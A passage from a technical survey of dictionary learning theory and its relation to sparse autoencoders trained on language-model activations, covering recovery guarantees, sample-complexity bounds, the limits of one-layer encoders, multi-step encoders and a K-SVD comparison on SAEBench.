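The true dictionary is stable under the tilt if μ is below 1 − p. For example, atoms with an inner product of 0.7 meet this condition if each is active in 20% of samples, but not if each is active in 40%.

Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, worked out the corresponding condition for all small movements of all atoms at once. It is sufficient and almost necessary: if the inequality holds strictly the wrong way round, the true dictionary is not a local minimum, and no algorithm that minimises the l1 norm can return it. If all pairs of atoms have the same positive inner product μ and each sample uses exactly k atoms, the condition is

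√k · μ < 1 − (k − 1)/(m − 1).

This inequality is also sufficient for any other square dictionary with coherence μ, and it allows k to grow in proportion to 1/μ². With 1,000 atoms and μ = 0.1, for example, up to 84 atoms can be active. Gribonval and Schnass's condition has √m in place of √k, so in this example it fails at every sparsity level if the atoms' inner products all equal 0.1. If the share of active atoms is fixed, on the order of m log m samples are enough.

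Wu and Yu found that their boundary agreed well with simulations for ten atoms. They started the algorithm at the true dictionary and checked whether it stayed there, which tests only the local claim.

In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) extended the local analysis to overcomplete dictionaries, noise and the Lasso objective that practitioners use. Their theorem requires Tropp's cumulative coherence for k atoms, μ₁(k), to be at most 1/4, all non-zero weights to be at least 4λ in size, and the noise to be small. The supports are random, but the weights within a support need not be independent. With on the order of d · m³ samples, the objective then very probably has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. The distance shrinks to zero as λ does if there is no noise, but with noise the proof generally leaves some distance however many samples there are. Some samples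 may also be outliers unrelated to the dictionary, if their total squared length is small enough.

The constants make this theorem hard to apply. Another of its conditions limits k according to the coherence and the spread of the weights. For a dictionary that joins two orthonormal bases with the lowest possible coherence, d has to exceed 20,000 before the condition allows even one active atom per sample. The result is therefore useful mainly for showing how the requirements grow. It also applies only near the true dictionary, and an algorithm that starts elsewhere may never get there.

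### Exact recovery of square dictionaries

Spielman and colleagues gave what they believed was the first efficient algorithm proven to find the whole dictionary. It needs no starting point and works for any invertible D, however coherent, but D must be square and the data noiseless.

One approach is to work with the rows of X instead of its columns. Each row contains one atom's weights across all samples. Since Y = DX and D is invertible, the rows of X and Y span the same space. If two atoms are each active in 5% of samples, mostly different ones, any weighted sum that includes both of their rows is non-zero in nearly 10%. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest non-zero vectors in the space, and finding them solves the problem.

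The same argument shows that, with high probability, on the order of m log m samples are enough to determine a square dictionary, if we consider only alternative factorizations in which no row of coefficients has more non-zero entries than the fullest row of X. This is far fewer samples than the combinatorial counts in the last section. The order cannot be lower when each sample has only a few active atoms, because every atom must appear at least once, and with k random active atoms per sample, it takes about (m/k) log m samples for all m to appear.

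Searching for the sparsest vector directly is intractable, so the algorithm, ER-SpUD, solves linear programs:

minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1.

The constraint excludes the useless answer w = 0. Spielman and colleagues set r to one of the samples, or to the sum of two. To see why, substitute z = Dᵀw and let b be the code of r. The program becomes

minimise ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1.

For random sparse codes, ‖zᵀX‖₁ is roughly proportional to ‖z‖₁. Under the constraint, ‖z‖₁ is smallest when z is nonzero only at the largest entry of b, which makes zᵀX a multiple of that atom's row of X. The program therefore recovers the row of the strongest atom in r, provided that atom is clearly stronger than the rest. If all active weights have the same size, no atom is strongest in a single sample. But when two samples share exactly one atom and its weights have the same sign, that atom has twice the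 weight of any other in their sum. After solving a program for each sample or pair, the algorithm keeps the m sparsest linearly independent rows and computes D from them.

The theorem requires an average of at least two and at most a constant times √m active atoms per sample, and a number of samples of order m² log² m. The upper limit on active atoms is close to the best possible for this method. At a somewhat higher density, of order √(m log m), a z spread over all the atoms in r has a lower objective value than the correct z, and the linear program almost always fails to return a row of X.

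Sun, Qu and Wright got past this barrier in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015). Wu and Yu report that the paper's non-convex algorithm provably recovers a square dictionary with k up to a constant fraction of m. An algorithm can therefore provably find the right answer using a non-convex objective if the data are random enough.

The row argument fails for overcomplete dictionaries. The rows of Y span at most d dimensions, so their span cannot contain all m rows of X when m is larger than d and the rows of X are linearly independent. Some atoms' weights are then not a fixed linear function of the data.

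### Overcomplete dictionaries with random codes

Theorists first used clustering to learn overcomplete dictionaries. Two samples that share an atom tend to have a large inner product, while two with no common atom have a small one if the atoms are incoherent and the codes very sparse. An algorithm can use these inner products to find groups of samples that all share one atom, and the main direction of each group approximates that atom.

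Agarwal and colleagues proved in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) that clustering recovers the dictionary approximately if k is at most of order d^(1/4) and m^(1/4). A second stage starts from this estimate and alternates between coding and dictionary updates. It recovers D exactly if all active weights are 1 or −1 at random and k is at most of order d^(1/5) and m^(1/6). Both stages need on the order of m(log m + log d) samples. Gribonval and colleagues list the further condition that k is at most of order 1/√μ.

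Arora, Ge and Moitra independently published a clustering method that allows more active atoms, up to order 1/(μ log d) or m^(2/5), whichever is smaller. It tolerates noise and weights of different sizes. Bringing k closer to 1/μ raises the power of d in the running time.

A year later, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, tried to explain why simple alternating methods do so much better in practice than the algorithms with proofs. They analysed a very cheap version. Let C be a lower limit on the size of the non-zero weights. Each round has two steps:

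1. Compute Dᵀy for each sample and set every entry smaller than C/2 in absolute value to zero. The result is the code x.
2. Average (y − Dx) sign(x)ᵀ over the samples, multiply the result by a step size of order m/k, and add it to D.

The coding step uses one matrix product and a threshold, with no solver. It works because the inner product of y with a nearly correct atom equals that atom's weight plus interference from the other atoms. With random signs and low coherence, the interference almost always stays below C/2, so the threshold finds the right support and signs.

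The second step moves each active atom towards the residual if its weight is positive and away from it if its weight is negative. Each atom is active in only about k/m of the samples, so its average update is small, and the large step size compensates for this. Arora and colleagues describe how a neural network could do this by storing D in its connections and changing each connection using only the activity at its two ends. They also analyse a variant of Olshausen and Field's original rule, which multiplies the residual by the weight instead of its sign.

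Their proof avoids the non-convexity with a comparison. If the true codes were known, the squared error would be a convex function of D, with its minimum at the true dictionary. The algorithm doesn't know these codes, but as long as it gets the signs right, its average step points roughly in the direction that would reduce this unknown function. On average, the step for atom i is proportional to

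true atom i − (a number close to 1) · current atom i + a systematic error of order k/d.

The distance to each true atom therefore shrinks by a constant factor each round until it is of order √(k/d). Modifying the coding step to remove the overlap with the atom being updated makes the final error negligible.

The theorem holds for k up to order 1/(μ log d), with m at most proportional to d. Each round needs about mk new samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Every atom must start within a distance of order 1/log d of a true atom. A random start has no guarantee, because almost any random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every true atom. Arora and colleagues also provide a method for finding a close enough start, which likewise needs about mk samples and can work without knowing m.

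The table leaves out constants, which are large or unknown.

| Result | Dictionary | Active atoms k | Starting point | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Yu | Square | Up to 1/μ² | Local result only | m log m |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Overcomplete | Cumulative coherence at most 1/4, and a limit that depends on the weights | Local result only | d · m³ |
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, any coherence | Up to √m | None needed | m² log² m |
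| Agarwal and colleagues, exact recovery | Overcomplete | Up to d^(1/5), m^(1/6) and 1/√μ | From clustering | m log(md) |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Overcomplete | Up to 1/(μ log d) and m^(2/5) | From clustering | m log m · (m/k² + k²), more for high accuracy |
| Arora and colleagues | Overcomplete, m proportional to d | Up to 1/(μ log d) | Within 1/log d of the truth, from a separate method | mk per round |

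For the Gemma-2-2B dictionary from the earlier sections (d = 2,304 and m = 16,384), 1/(μ log d) is about 7 at the lowest possible coherence, 0.0193, and about 1 for a random dictionary, while d^(1/5) is just under 5. These limits on k, the number of active atoms, are rough because the constants are missing, but sparse autoencoders on language models often have tens or hundreds of active atoms. A method by Barak and colleagues allows k to be almost proportional to d, but Arora and colleagues state that its running time becomes exponential at a useful accuracy.

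### How many samples any method needs

Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, study how accurately any method can estimate D, even with unlimited computing time. They treat learning as communication over a noisy channel. The data are generated by one dictionary from a list of clearly different ones, so a method that always estimates D accurately could tell which one it was. But noisy samples carry only limited information about the choice, so with too few of them every method must sometimes make a large error.

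For random supports and a dictionary that roughly preserves the length of k-sparse codes, the worst-case squared error, summed over all atoms, is at least

a constant · m²/(N · SNR),

once N is large enough. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the average squared length of Dx divided by that of the noise. At a fixed SNR, the number of samples must therefore grow with the square of m to keep the total error below a given level.

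Simple counting gives the same formula. An atom is active in about Nk/m samples, so more atoms means fewer samples for each. The error in each entry of an atom is inversely proportional to this number, and there are dm entries to estimate. In the proof of this bound, the learner is given the true codes, so the bound measures only the difficulty of averaging out noise, not of finding the codes.

The square comes from adding up the errors of all atoms. For a fixed average error per atom, the required number of samples grows only in proportion to m. The constant in Jung and colleagues' bound is also small, about 1/1,600. With 16,384 atoms and noise as strong as the signal, a total squared error of 1 requires at least 168,000 samples, and an average of 0.01 per atom requires at least about 1,000. Sparse autoencoders for language models can train on billions of activation vectors, far more than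 this bound requires. Without noise, the bound sets no minimum, and the only remaining requirement is that every atom must appear in the samples.

Some methods come close to this limit. Jung and colleagues show that for dictionaries near the identity matrix, a simple thresholding method achieves the same growth in m and N when the noise is weak in each entry but stronger than the signal in total. The d · m³ samples in Gribonval and colleagues' theorem are far more than the bound requires. For the Gemma dictionary, that would be about 10¹⁶ samples, so either the local analysis is loose or the l1 objective uses samples inefficiently.

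### What random codes exclude

The recovery theorems for overcomplete dictionaries need far fewer samples than the combinatorial uniqueness theorems because they assume random supports. Arora and colleagues assume that each atom is active with probability within a constant factor of k/m, and that both atoms in any pair are active at once with probability within a constant factor of k²/m². All atoms must therefore be about equally common, and no two may occur together much more often than chance.

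Under this assumption, whether an atom for elephants is active cannot depend on whether an atom for animals is active. With 100 of 16,384 atoms active, each atom occurs in about 0.6% of samples, and a typical pair occurs together in 0.004%. If elephants never occur without animals, those two atoms occur together in 0.6% of samples, 164 times as often as the model predicts.

Such a dependence affects the algorithms as well as the proofs. In the tilting calculation, p is the probability that atom 1 is active when atom 2 is. If atom 1 always accompanies atom 2, then p = 1, and the term that makes tilting raise the l1 norm disappears. Any non-zero inner product between the two atoms then means that some tilt lowers the l1 norm, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. Clustering is also harder, because all samples that contain the elephant atom also contain the animal atom. In Arora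 and colleagues' update, the systematic error no longer shrinks with k/d, because it depends on how often other atoms accompany the one being updated.

Most of the models also require positive and negative weights to balance out, which both the tilting calculation and the thresholding proof use to cancel interference. Non-negative codes have no such cancellation. Subtracting the average data vector centres the weights, but inactive atoms then have small negative weights instead of zeros, so the codes are no longer sparse. Several theorems also require every non-zero weight to exceed a fixed minimum size, which excludes atoms that are sometimes only weakly active. Gribonval and colleagues allow weights within a support to depend on one another, but they still draw the supports uniformly at random.

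## The sparse autoencoder as dictionary learning with a one-step encoder

A sparse autoencoder computes codes with an encoder instead of a solver, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. This is called amortised inference because the work of finding codes is done once, during training, instead of being repeated for every input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best sparse code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

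### The same objective with one more constraint

The l1 version of dictionary learning minimises ½‖Y − DX‖² + λ‖X‖₁ over D and X. A standard sparse autoencoder minimises the same expression, but each code must have the form

x = ReLU(Wy + b),

where W is now the encoder's weight matrix, with m rows and d columns, and b is a column of m biases. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes the autoencoder in this way, as l1 dictionary learning with non-negative codes plus a constraint from the encoder. A constraint can only raise a minimum, so the best autoencoder never beats the best dictionary and non-negative codes on this objective.

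| Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Dictionary D | Decoder weights, one column per latent |
| Code x | Latents |
| Subtracting the mean from the data | Decoder bias |
| Lasso penalty | l1 penalty on the latents, or a sparse activation function |
| Solver for each sample | Encoder |
| Alternating updates of X and D | Gradient descent on encoder and decoder together |
| Replacing unused atoms | Restarting dead latents |

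Computing every code with the same encoder removes most of the free variables. With Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 atoms, optimizing a separate code for each of the 8 billion activation vectors would involve 3.3 × 10¹³ variables, while the encoder has about 2.1 million parameters.

Gradient descent updates both the encoder W and the decoder D after each batch. Let r = y − Dx be the residual of one sample. Atom dᵢ moves by a small multiple of xᵢr, which is Olshausen and Field's original rule. If latent i is active, row i of W also moves by a small multiple of (dᵢᵀr − λ)y. ISTA would use the inner product dᵢᵀr to correct this sample's code, while the autoencoder uses it to correct the encoder so that similar inputs get better codes later.

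A latent that is inactive on a sample gets no gradient from it. If it is inactive on every sample, it never changes, like the unused atom in the K-SVD example. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) dealt with this by pointing such latents in new random directions every 15,000 steps.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that the encoder avoids the difficult joint optimisation over codes and dictionary. The encoder makes training practical on billions of samples, but the optimisation problem remains non-convex. Dorrell shows that it can be rewritten as a convex problem if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N samples, which means at least 500,500 atoms for 1,000 samples.

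### Why atom length matters

As in classical dictionary learning, an l1 penalty works only if something stops the atoms from growing while the latents shrink.

Bricken and colleagues kept every atom at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but weighted each latent by its atom's length in the penalty, which becomes λ times the sum of ‖dᵢ‖xᵢ. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same optima up to scale. Dividing each atom by its length and multiplying its latent by that length turns any solution of the weighted problem into a unit-length solution with the same reconstruction and penalty. A ReLU encoder can produce the rescaled latents, because multiplying a row of W and its bias by a positive number multiplies the latent by that number.

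A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't depend on how large their values are, so lengthening the atoms doesn't reduce it. Unit-length atoms are still useful because they make the values of different latents comparable.

### The encoder as one step of ISTA

Start ISTA at x = 0. The residual is then y itself, so the first step takes the inner products Dᵀy, divides them by L and soft-thresholds the result at λ/L. With non-negative codes, this gives

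x = max(Dᵀy/L − λ/L, 0) = (1/L) · ReLU(Dᵀy − λ).

Apart from the overall factor 1/L, this is an encoder with tied weights (W = Dᵀ) and every bias equal to −λ. Zhu and colleagues derive the usual untied encoder by replacing Dᵀ and the thresholds with free parameters. Training can then bring the single step closer to the full solution than ISTA's first step is.

For the three atoms and y = (0.75, 0.433), the inner products are 0.75, 0 and −0.75. With tied weights, a threshold of 0.1 and no factor 1/L, the encoder returns (0.65, 0, 0). It misses atom 2, whose true weight is 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the Lasso objective is 0.164 for this code and 0.13 for the Lasso solution, (0.8, 0.3, 0). The amortisation gap on this sample is the difference, 0.034. ISTA would find atom 2 at its second step, but the encoder performs only one step.

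### Four activation functions

Other penalties lead to other activation functions. Suppose that a latent has the value u before the activation function, its pre-activation. The classical one-step rule replaces u with the number v that minimises ½(v − u)² plus the penalty on v. Zhu and colleagues use this rule to match the common activation functions to penalties:

- **ReLU** with a threshold comes from the l1 penalty on non-negative codes, as above.
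- **JumpReLU** comes from a fixed charge λ for each active latent. Keeping v = u costs λ, while setting v to zero costs ½u², so the latent stays on if u exceeds √(2λ).
- **TopK** comes from a limit of k active, non-negative latents. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets any negative ones among them to zero.
- **AbsTopK**, Zhu and colleagues' own proposal, has the same limit but allows negative weights. It keeps the k pre-activations that are largest in absolute value.

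| Activation function | Subtracts a threshold from active latents | Negative weights | Output for y = (0.75, 0.433), tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 0.1 | Yes | No | (0.65, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.1 | No | No | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | No | No | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | No | Yes | (0.75, 0, −0.75) |

JumpReLU and TopK avoid the shrinkage that the threshold causes, but they still return 0.75 for atom 1 instead of 1. The difference is due to interference, because atom 2 points partly away from atom 1 and lowers the inner product. An l1 term in the training loss can also cause shrinkage, whatever the activation function. Gated sparse autoencoders, which O'Neill and colleagues list among the remedies, use one part of the encoder to choose the active latents and another to estimate their size. This resembles the classical fix of keeping the Lasso's support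 and refitting the weights by least squares, but the gated encoder doesn't solve a least-squares problem.

Shrinkage is a more likely cause of the weaker results of ReLU autoencoders than the vanishing penalty that Zhu and colleagues propose. They reason that the penalty vanishes because a plain ReLU has no threshold, but a negative encoder bias acts as one.

In the example, AbsTopK's output has the right direction but is 1.5 times too long. Restoring the factor 1/L gives (0.5, 0, −0.5), which fits y exactly with two atoms. Basis pursuit finds the same code when negative weights are allowed, but a different code produced the signal. Allowing negative weights can therefore make a signal easier to reconstruct while making its true code harder to identify.

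The case for negative weights is that many concepts have two opposite directions. A signed code can represent *male* and *female* with a single atom, while a non-negative code needs two. Zhu and colleagues show an AbsTopK latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In their tests on four language models, AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels.

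*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite on the language model Pythia-160M, where switching from TopK to AbsTopK raised the error from 0.166 to 0.177. On artificial data whose true weights were both positive and negative, the switch lowered the error from 0.447 to 0.318. The paper suggests that differences in training explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results, so it is unclear how much real activations gain from signed codes.

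### Why one layer cannot be exact

For a signal with weight a on atom 1 and weight c on atom 2, the inner products with the three atoms are a − c/2, c − a/2 and −(a + c)/2. Even with no threshold, latent 2 of the tied encoder turns on only if c is more than half of a. The example signal, with weights 1 and 0.5, lies exactly on the boundary.

Untying W from D can fix this for some signals. If the encoder rows are (1, 0.577) for latent 1, (0, 1.155) for latent 2 and atom 3 for latent 3, with all biases zero, the encoder returns both weights exactly for every mixture of atoms 1 and 2. The rows for latents 1 and 2 no longer point along their own atoms. Each is perpendicular to the other atom, so that atom's weight doesn't affect its output. But if a signal has weight a on atom 1 and weight c on atom 3, latent 1 returns a − c instead of a, or zero if c is larger.

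No choice of W and b works for all mixtures. With non-negative weights, every point in the plane has exactly one code with at most two atoms. Atom 1 is in that code for every direction between −120 and 120 degrees, a sector of 240 degrees. A ReLU latent is active where its row's inner product with y, plus its bias, is positive. That region is a half-plane, or the whole plane or nothing if the row is zero, so it cannot match the sector. Far from the origin, where the bias no longer matters, a half-plane covers only 180 degrees, so the latent misses atom 1 in at least a quarter of the directions in which it is present.

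One hidden layer would be enough here. If y₁ and y₂ are the two coordinates of y, the exact weight of atom 1 is

ReLU(y₁ + |y₂|/√3),

and |y₂| equals ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(−y₂). For the example signal, this gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. Rotating the formula by 120 degrees gives the weights of the other atoms.

The half-plane argument extends to any overcomplete dictionary whose atoms can occur alone and in every pair, with any positive weights. Consider latent i and some other atom j:

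1. When only atom j is present, latent i must stay off, however large the weight of atom j. Row i of W therefore cannot have a positive inner product with atom j.
2. When atoms i and j are both present, latent i must stay on, however large the weight of atom j. The inner product therefore cannot be negative either.
3. Row i must then be perpendicular to every other atom, but not to atom i, so atom i is not a weighted sum of the others.
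4. If this is true for every latent, the m atoms are linearly independent, which is impossible when m exceeds d.

A one-layer ReLU encoder therefore cannot even find all the supports, let alone the weights.

O'Neill and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for exact weights. If m exceeds d and signals can contain any two atoms, no one-layer ReLU encoder returns the right code for every signal. In their proof, the pre-activations of m one-atom signals form an m by m matrix. Adding pairs of these signals shows that all entries off the diagonal would have to be zero, so the matrix would have rank m. But the signals have only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. The theorem also assumes the restricted isometry property, but the proof does not use it. The property only ensures that a good solver could recover the codes. The theorem does not give the size of the gap.

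It also leaves out signals with a single atom, for which one layer can be exact, as Shi and colleagues show for the three atoms. If only atom 1 is present, with weight a, the pre-activations are a, −a/2 and −a/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero.

The half-plane argument does not apply to TopK, because TopK compares latents with each other. With k = 2 and tied weights, it ranks the two true atoms first for every two-atom signal in the example. However, it still gives them the values a − c/2 and c − a/2, and sets the smaller one to zero if it is negative. Refitting the two top-ranked atoms to y by least squares would give the exact code.

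### How large the gap is in experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three atoms active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated weights, after matching latents to true atoms. They first trained encoders directly on the true codes. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. With 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time, the difference was slightly bigger.

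In another test, the methods also had to learn the dictionary from 1,024 samples. Sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder on the codes. Both sparse coding and the hidden-layer encoder scored about 10% higher than the autoencoder on the dictionary. A weak encoder can therefore make the learned atoms less accurate, as well as the codes. When some atoms were much more common than others, sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin.

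The true weights came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative weights, so part of sparse coding's lead may come from this restriction. The comparison between one-layer and hidden-layer encoders is more informative, since both encoders end in the same activation function.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with d = 768. The one-layer autoencoder had a normalised error of 0.061 with 35.7 active latents on average. An encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units had a lower error, 0.055, and fewer active latents, 31.1, but it needs about 149 million multiplications per input, compared with 13 million for the one-layer encoder. Sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, but only about 18.6 active atoms after tiny weights were removed. O'Neill and colleagues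 say they had not optimised sparse coding for this scale.

Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder because a stronger one might find features that the language model cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since a transformer's activations result from many layers of computation. As evidence, they asked GPT-4o to describe 500 latents from each method and then predict from each description which text would activate the latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. This result addresses the concern that stronger encoders produce uninterpretable latents. It does not show that the language model uses those latents, because a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation.

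### Encoders with several steps

Researchers trained encoders to produce sparse codes before using such encoders on language models. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2010) did so in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, a report written in 2008. They wanted to use sparse codes to recognise objects, but solving for the codes took too long, so they trained a one-layer encoder together with the dictionary. Their objective also penalised the distance between the encoder's prediction and the actual code, so the two could still differ during training. A sparse autoencoder uses the prediction itself as the code.

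*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) identified the main weakness of one-layer encoders, which is that they compute each latent without regard to the others. If two nearly identical atoms both match the input well, the encoder turns both on. A solver would use one atom to account for the input and switch the other off, which is called explaining away.

Their solution, learned ISTA, writes a few steps of ISTA as the layers of a network:

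xₙ₊₁ = h(Wy + Sxₙ),

where h is soft thresholding. In ordinary ISTA, W is Dᵀ/L and S is I − DᵀD/L, with I the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries of S make active atoms suppress atoms that resemble them and support atoms that point away from them. In the three-atom example, all of these entries are 1/3. After the first step, latent 1 is 0.433, which adds 0.144 to latent 2. Subtracting the threshold of 0.067 leaves 0.078, and latent 2 is on.

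Learned ISTA trains W, S and the thresholds instead of computing them from D. Gregor and LeCun trained it to predict the optimal codes of 10 by 10 image patches for two fixed dictionaries. The table gives the squared error of the predicted codes.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |
| Trained one-layer encoder | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| Learned ISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
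| Learned ISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Learned ISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 steps to match a single step of learned ISTA with the smaller dictionary, and 35 with the larger. Gregor and LeCun explain that learned ISTA only has to work for inputs like those in its training data, while FISTA works for any input. They give no guarantee that running the trained network for more steps would bring it closer to the optimal code.

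*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* puts five steps of this kind, with AbsTopK in place of soft thresholding, into an autoencoder with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. On artificial data with independent random atoms, the error fell from 0.318 for the one-layer model to 0.001, so almost all of the one-layer model's error had come from its encoder. On Pythia-160M the error fell only from 0.179 to 0.148, so most of it must have other sources, such as structure that no sparse code of this size captures, or imperfect training. The matrix S alone has about 17 million entries, compared with 3 million for W.

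Costa and colleagues (2025) instead used matching pursuit as the encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their autoencoder has no separate encoder matrix W, and training backpropagates through all the steps of the pursuit to adjust the dictionary. Each step multiplies by the whole dictionary, so finding a code with 100 atoms takes about 100 times as much computation as running a one-layer encoder.

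The matching-pursuit autoencoder's reconstruction error cannot rise from one step to the next, so a user can choose the number of active atoms after training. A TopK autoencoder can get worse if k differs from its training value. On activations from four vision models, the matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed more of the variance than the alternatives did with the same number of active atoms. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar benefits in small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

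Costa and colleagues also tested the matching-pursuit autoencoder on an artificial hierarchy of 20 atoms, in which three of 11 parent atoms had three children each. Parents and children were perpendicular, but atoms on the same level could overlap. Standard autoencoders mixed the child atoms with their parents, while the matching-pursuit version recovered both levels as long as the overlaps were small or moderate. The test suits the method because subtracting a parent's contribution leaves a perpendicular child unchanged. Costa and colleagues warn that the method may be a poor fit for data without this structure, and that its greedy choices can fail under strong noise.

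On the vision models, its dictionaries had higher cumulative coherence than those of standard autoencoders, but the atoms it used together on one input overlapped less. A one-layer encoder distinguishes atoms only by their inner products with y, which penalises overlap anywhere in the dictionary. An encoder that works on the residual can tolerate similar atoms if they rarely occur together.

### When one layer finds the right atoms

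*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that one ReLU layer can do much better than the impossibility results suggest. The proof assumes that every active atom has weight 1, and the encoder only has to identify which atoms are active. The encoder has tied weights, and latent i turns on if the inner product of its weight vector with y exceeds the latent's average interference by more than one half.

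The interference on a latent is a sum of many small overlaps, which mostly cancel if atoms are active independently. Suppose the unit-length atoms are spread evenly, so that DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and their coherence is well below 1/log m. The encoder then finds the whole support with high probability when the average number of active atoms is up to order d/log m. If it must recover every possible support, the limit falls to order √d, because for some supports the overlaps all add up instead of cancelling.

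The limit for all supports is easy to compute for a given dictionary. For each atom, the calculation adds its k largest positive overlaps with other atoms to the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones. Suitable biases exist if and only if this total is below 1 for every atom. This test compares the highest pre-activation a latent can have when its atom is absent with the lowest it can have when the atom is present. It requires only the matrix DᵀD, unlike a test of the restricted isometry property.

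For the three atoms, the limit is k = 2. If atoms 1 and 2 both have weight 1, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the encoder identifies both atoms. It missed atom 2 in the example signal because that atom had only half the weight of atom 1. Even with the right support, the encoder returns the wrong weights, 0.5 for each atom instead of 1. Doubling its output would correct this, but a single atom of weight 1 would then get the weight 2.

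The theorem therefore does not contradict the impossibility results. The argument about supports lets one weight be arbitrarily larger than another, while the theorem assumes all weights are equal. O'Neill and colleagues require the encoder to recover the exact weights, while the theorem requires it to recover only the support. A second part of the theorem keeps the error of every weight below a tolerance, but the number of active atoms it permits shrinks at least as fast as the square of that tolerance and reaches zero before the weights are exact. If the supports are random, the limit on active atoms rises from order √d to order d/log m. O'Neill and colleagues likewise note that earlier theorems on one-layer encoders cover most random codes, not all codes. Arora and colleagues' thresholding step, described in the last section, is also a one-layer encoder that relies on random codes.

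The constants make the guarantee weaker for language models. The theorem for random supports allows about 12 active atoms on average, given the dimensions of the Gemma-2-2B dictionary (d = 2,304 and m = 16,384), the lowest conceivable coherence and a 1% chance of failure. It requires a coherence below 0.05, so it does not cover a random dictionary, whose coherence is about 0.12. The bound is conservative, but the encoder starts to fail at realistic numbers of active atoms. With 100 atoms active in an evenly spread dictionary, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so roughly 75 inactive latents would cross the threshold of one half along with the 100 true ones.

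Unequal weights make this harder. Detecting an atom with a tenth of the usual weight requires interference ten times smaller. Since interference grows with the square root of the number of active atoms, only about a hundredth as many can be active.

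## What happens when a classical solver replaces the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders differ from classical dictionary learning in how they compute codes and how they fit the atoms. If either difference makes the results worse, a classical algorithm should do better on the same activations. Valentin and colleagues scaled K-SVD up to language models and found that it did about as well as sparse autoencoders on benchmarks. They took this as a sign that autoencoders already find strong solutions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared learned atoms with known ones and found that the autoencoders' atoms point in substantially wrong directions. These findings can both be true because benchmark scores and closeness to known atoms are different measures.

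### Making K-SVD fast enough

K-SVD alternates between coding the samples and updating the atoms one by one. For the coding, Valentin and colleagues use matching pursuit, which normally multiplies the residual by the whole dictionary D at every step. They avoid this by computing DᵀD and DᵀY once for each batch of samples Y. Subtracting c times atom j from the residual lowers its inner products with all atoms by c times column j of DᵀD, so each step only has to find the largest stored inner product and subtract that scaled column from the list. With 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, each step takes about 4,000 multiplications instead of 9.4 million.

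The atom updates are harder to speed up because each one uses the results of the previous one. DB-KSVD, the new version, updates 128 atoms at a time, each on its own processor thread, and shares the results before starting the next group. Updates in the same group therefore don't use each other's results, but this hardly slowed convergence. Each update needs only the leading singular vector of the error matrix, which the algorithm computes from a d by d matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of samples.

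Learning a dictionary of 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activation vectors took about 8 minutes with k = 20. From timings on a smaller problem, Valentin and colleagues estimate that ordinary K-SVD would have taken over 30 days. Denser codes are much slower, and at k = 80 each batch took about 60 times as long. The running time is now manageable at this scale, although *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) calls K-SVD "often prohibitively expensive" for language models. That paper uses dictionaries to compress stored activations. It still learns the atoms by gradient descent but replaces the trained encoder with a fixed coding procedure.

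### Similar scores on SAEBench

A language model's true features are unknown, so *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight indirect measures of quality and reports scores for more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Valentin and colleagues used six of these measures.

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and see how well the model still predicts the next token |
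| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Absorption | Check whether a latent for a general property, such as a word's first letter, fails on words where more specific latents take over |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on only a few latents |
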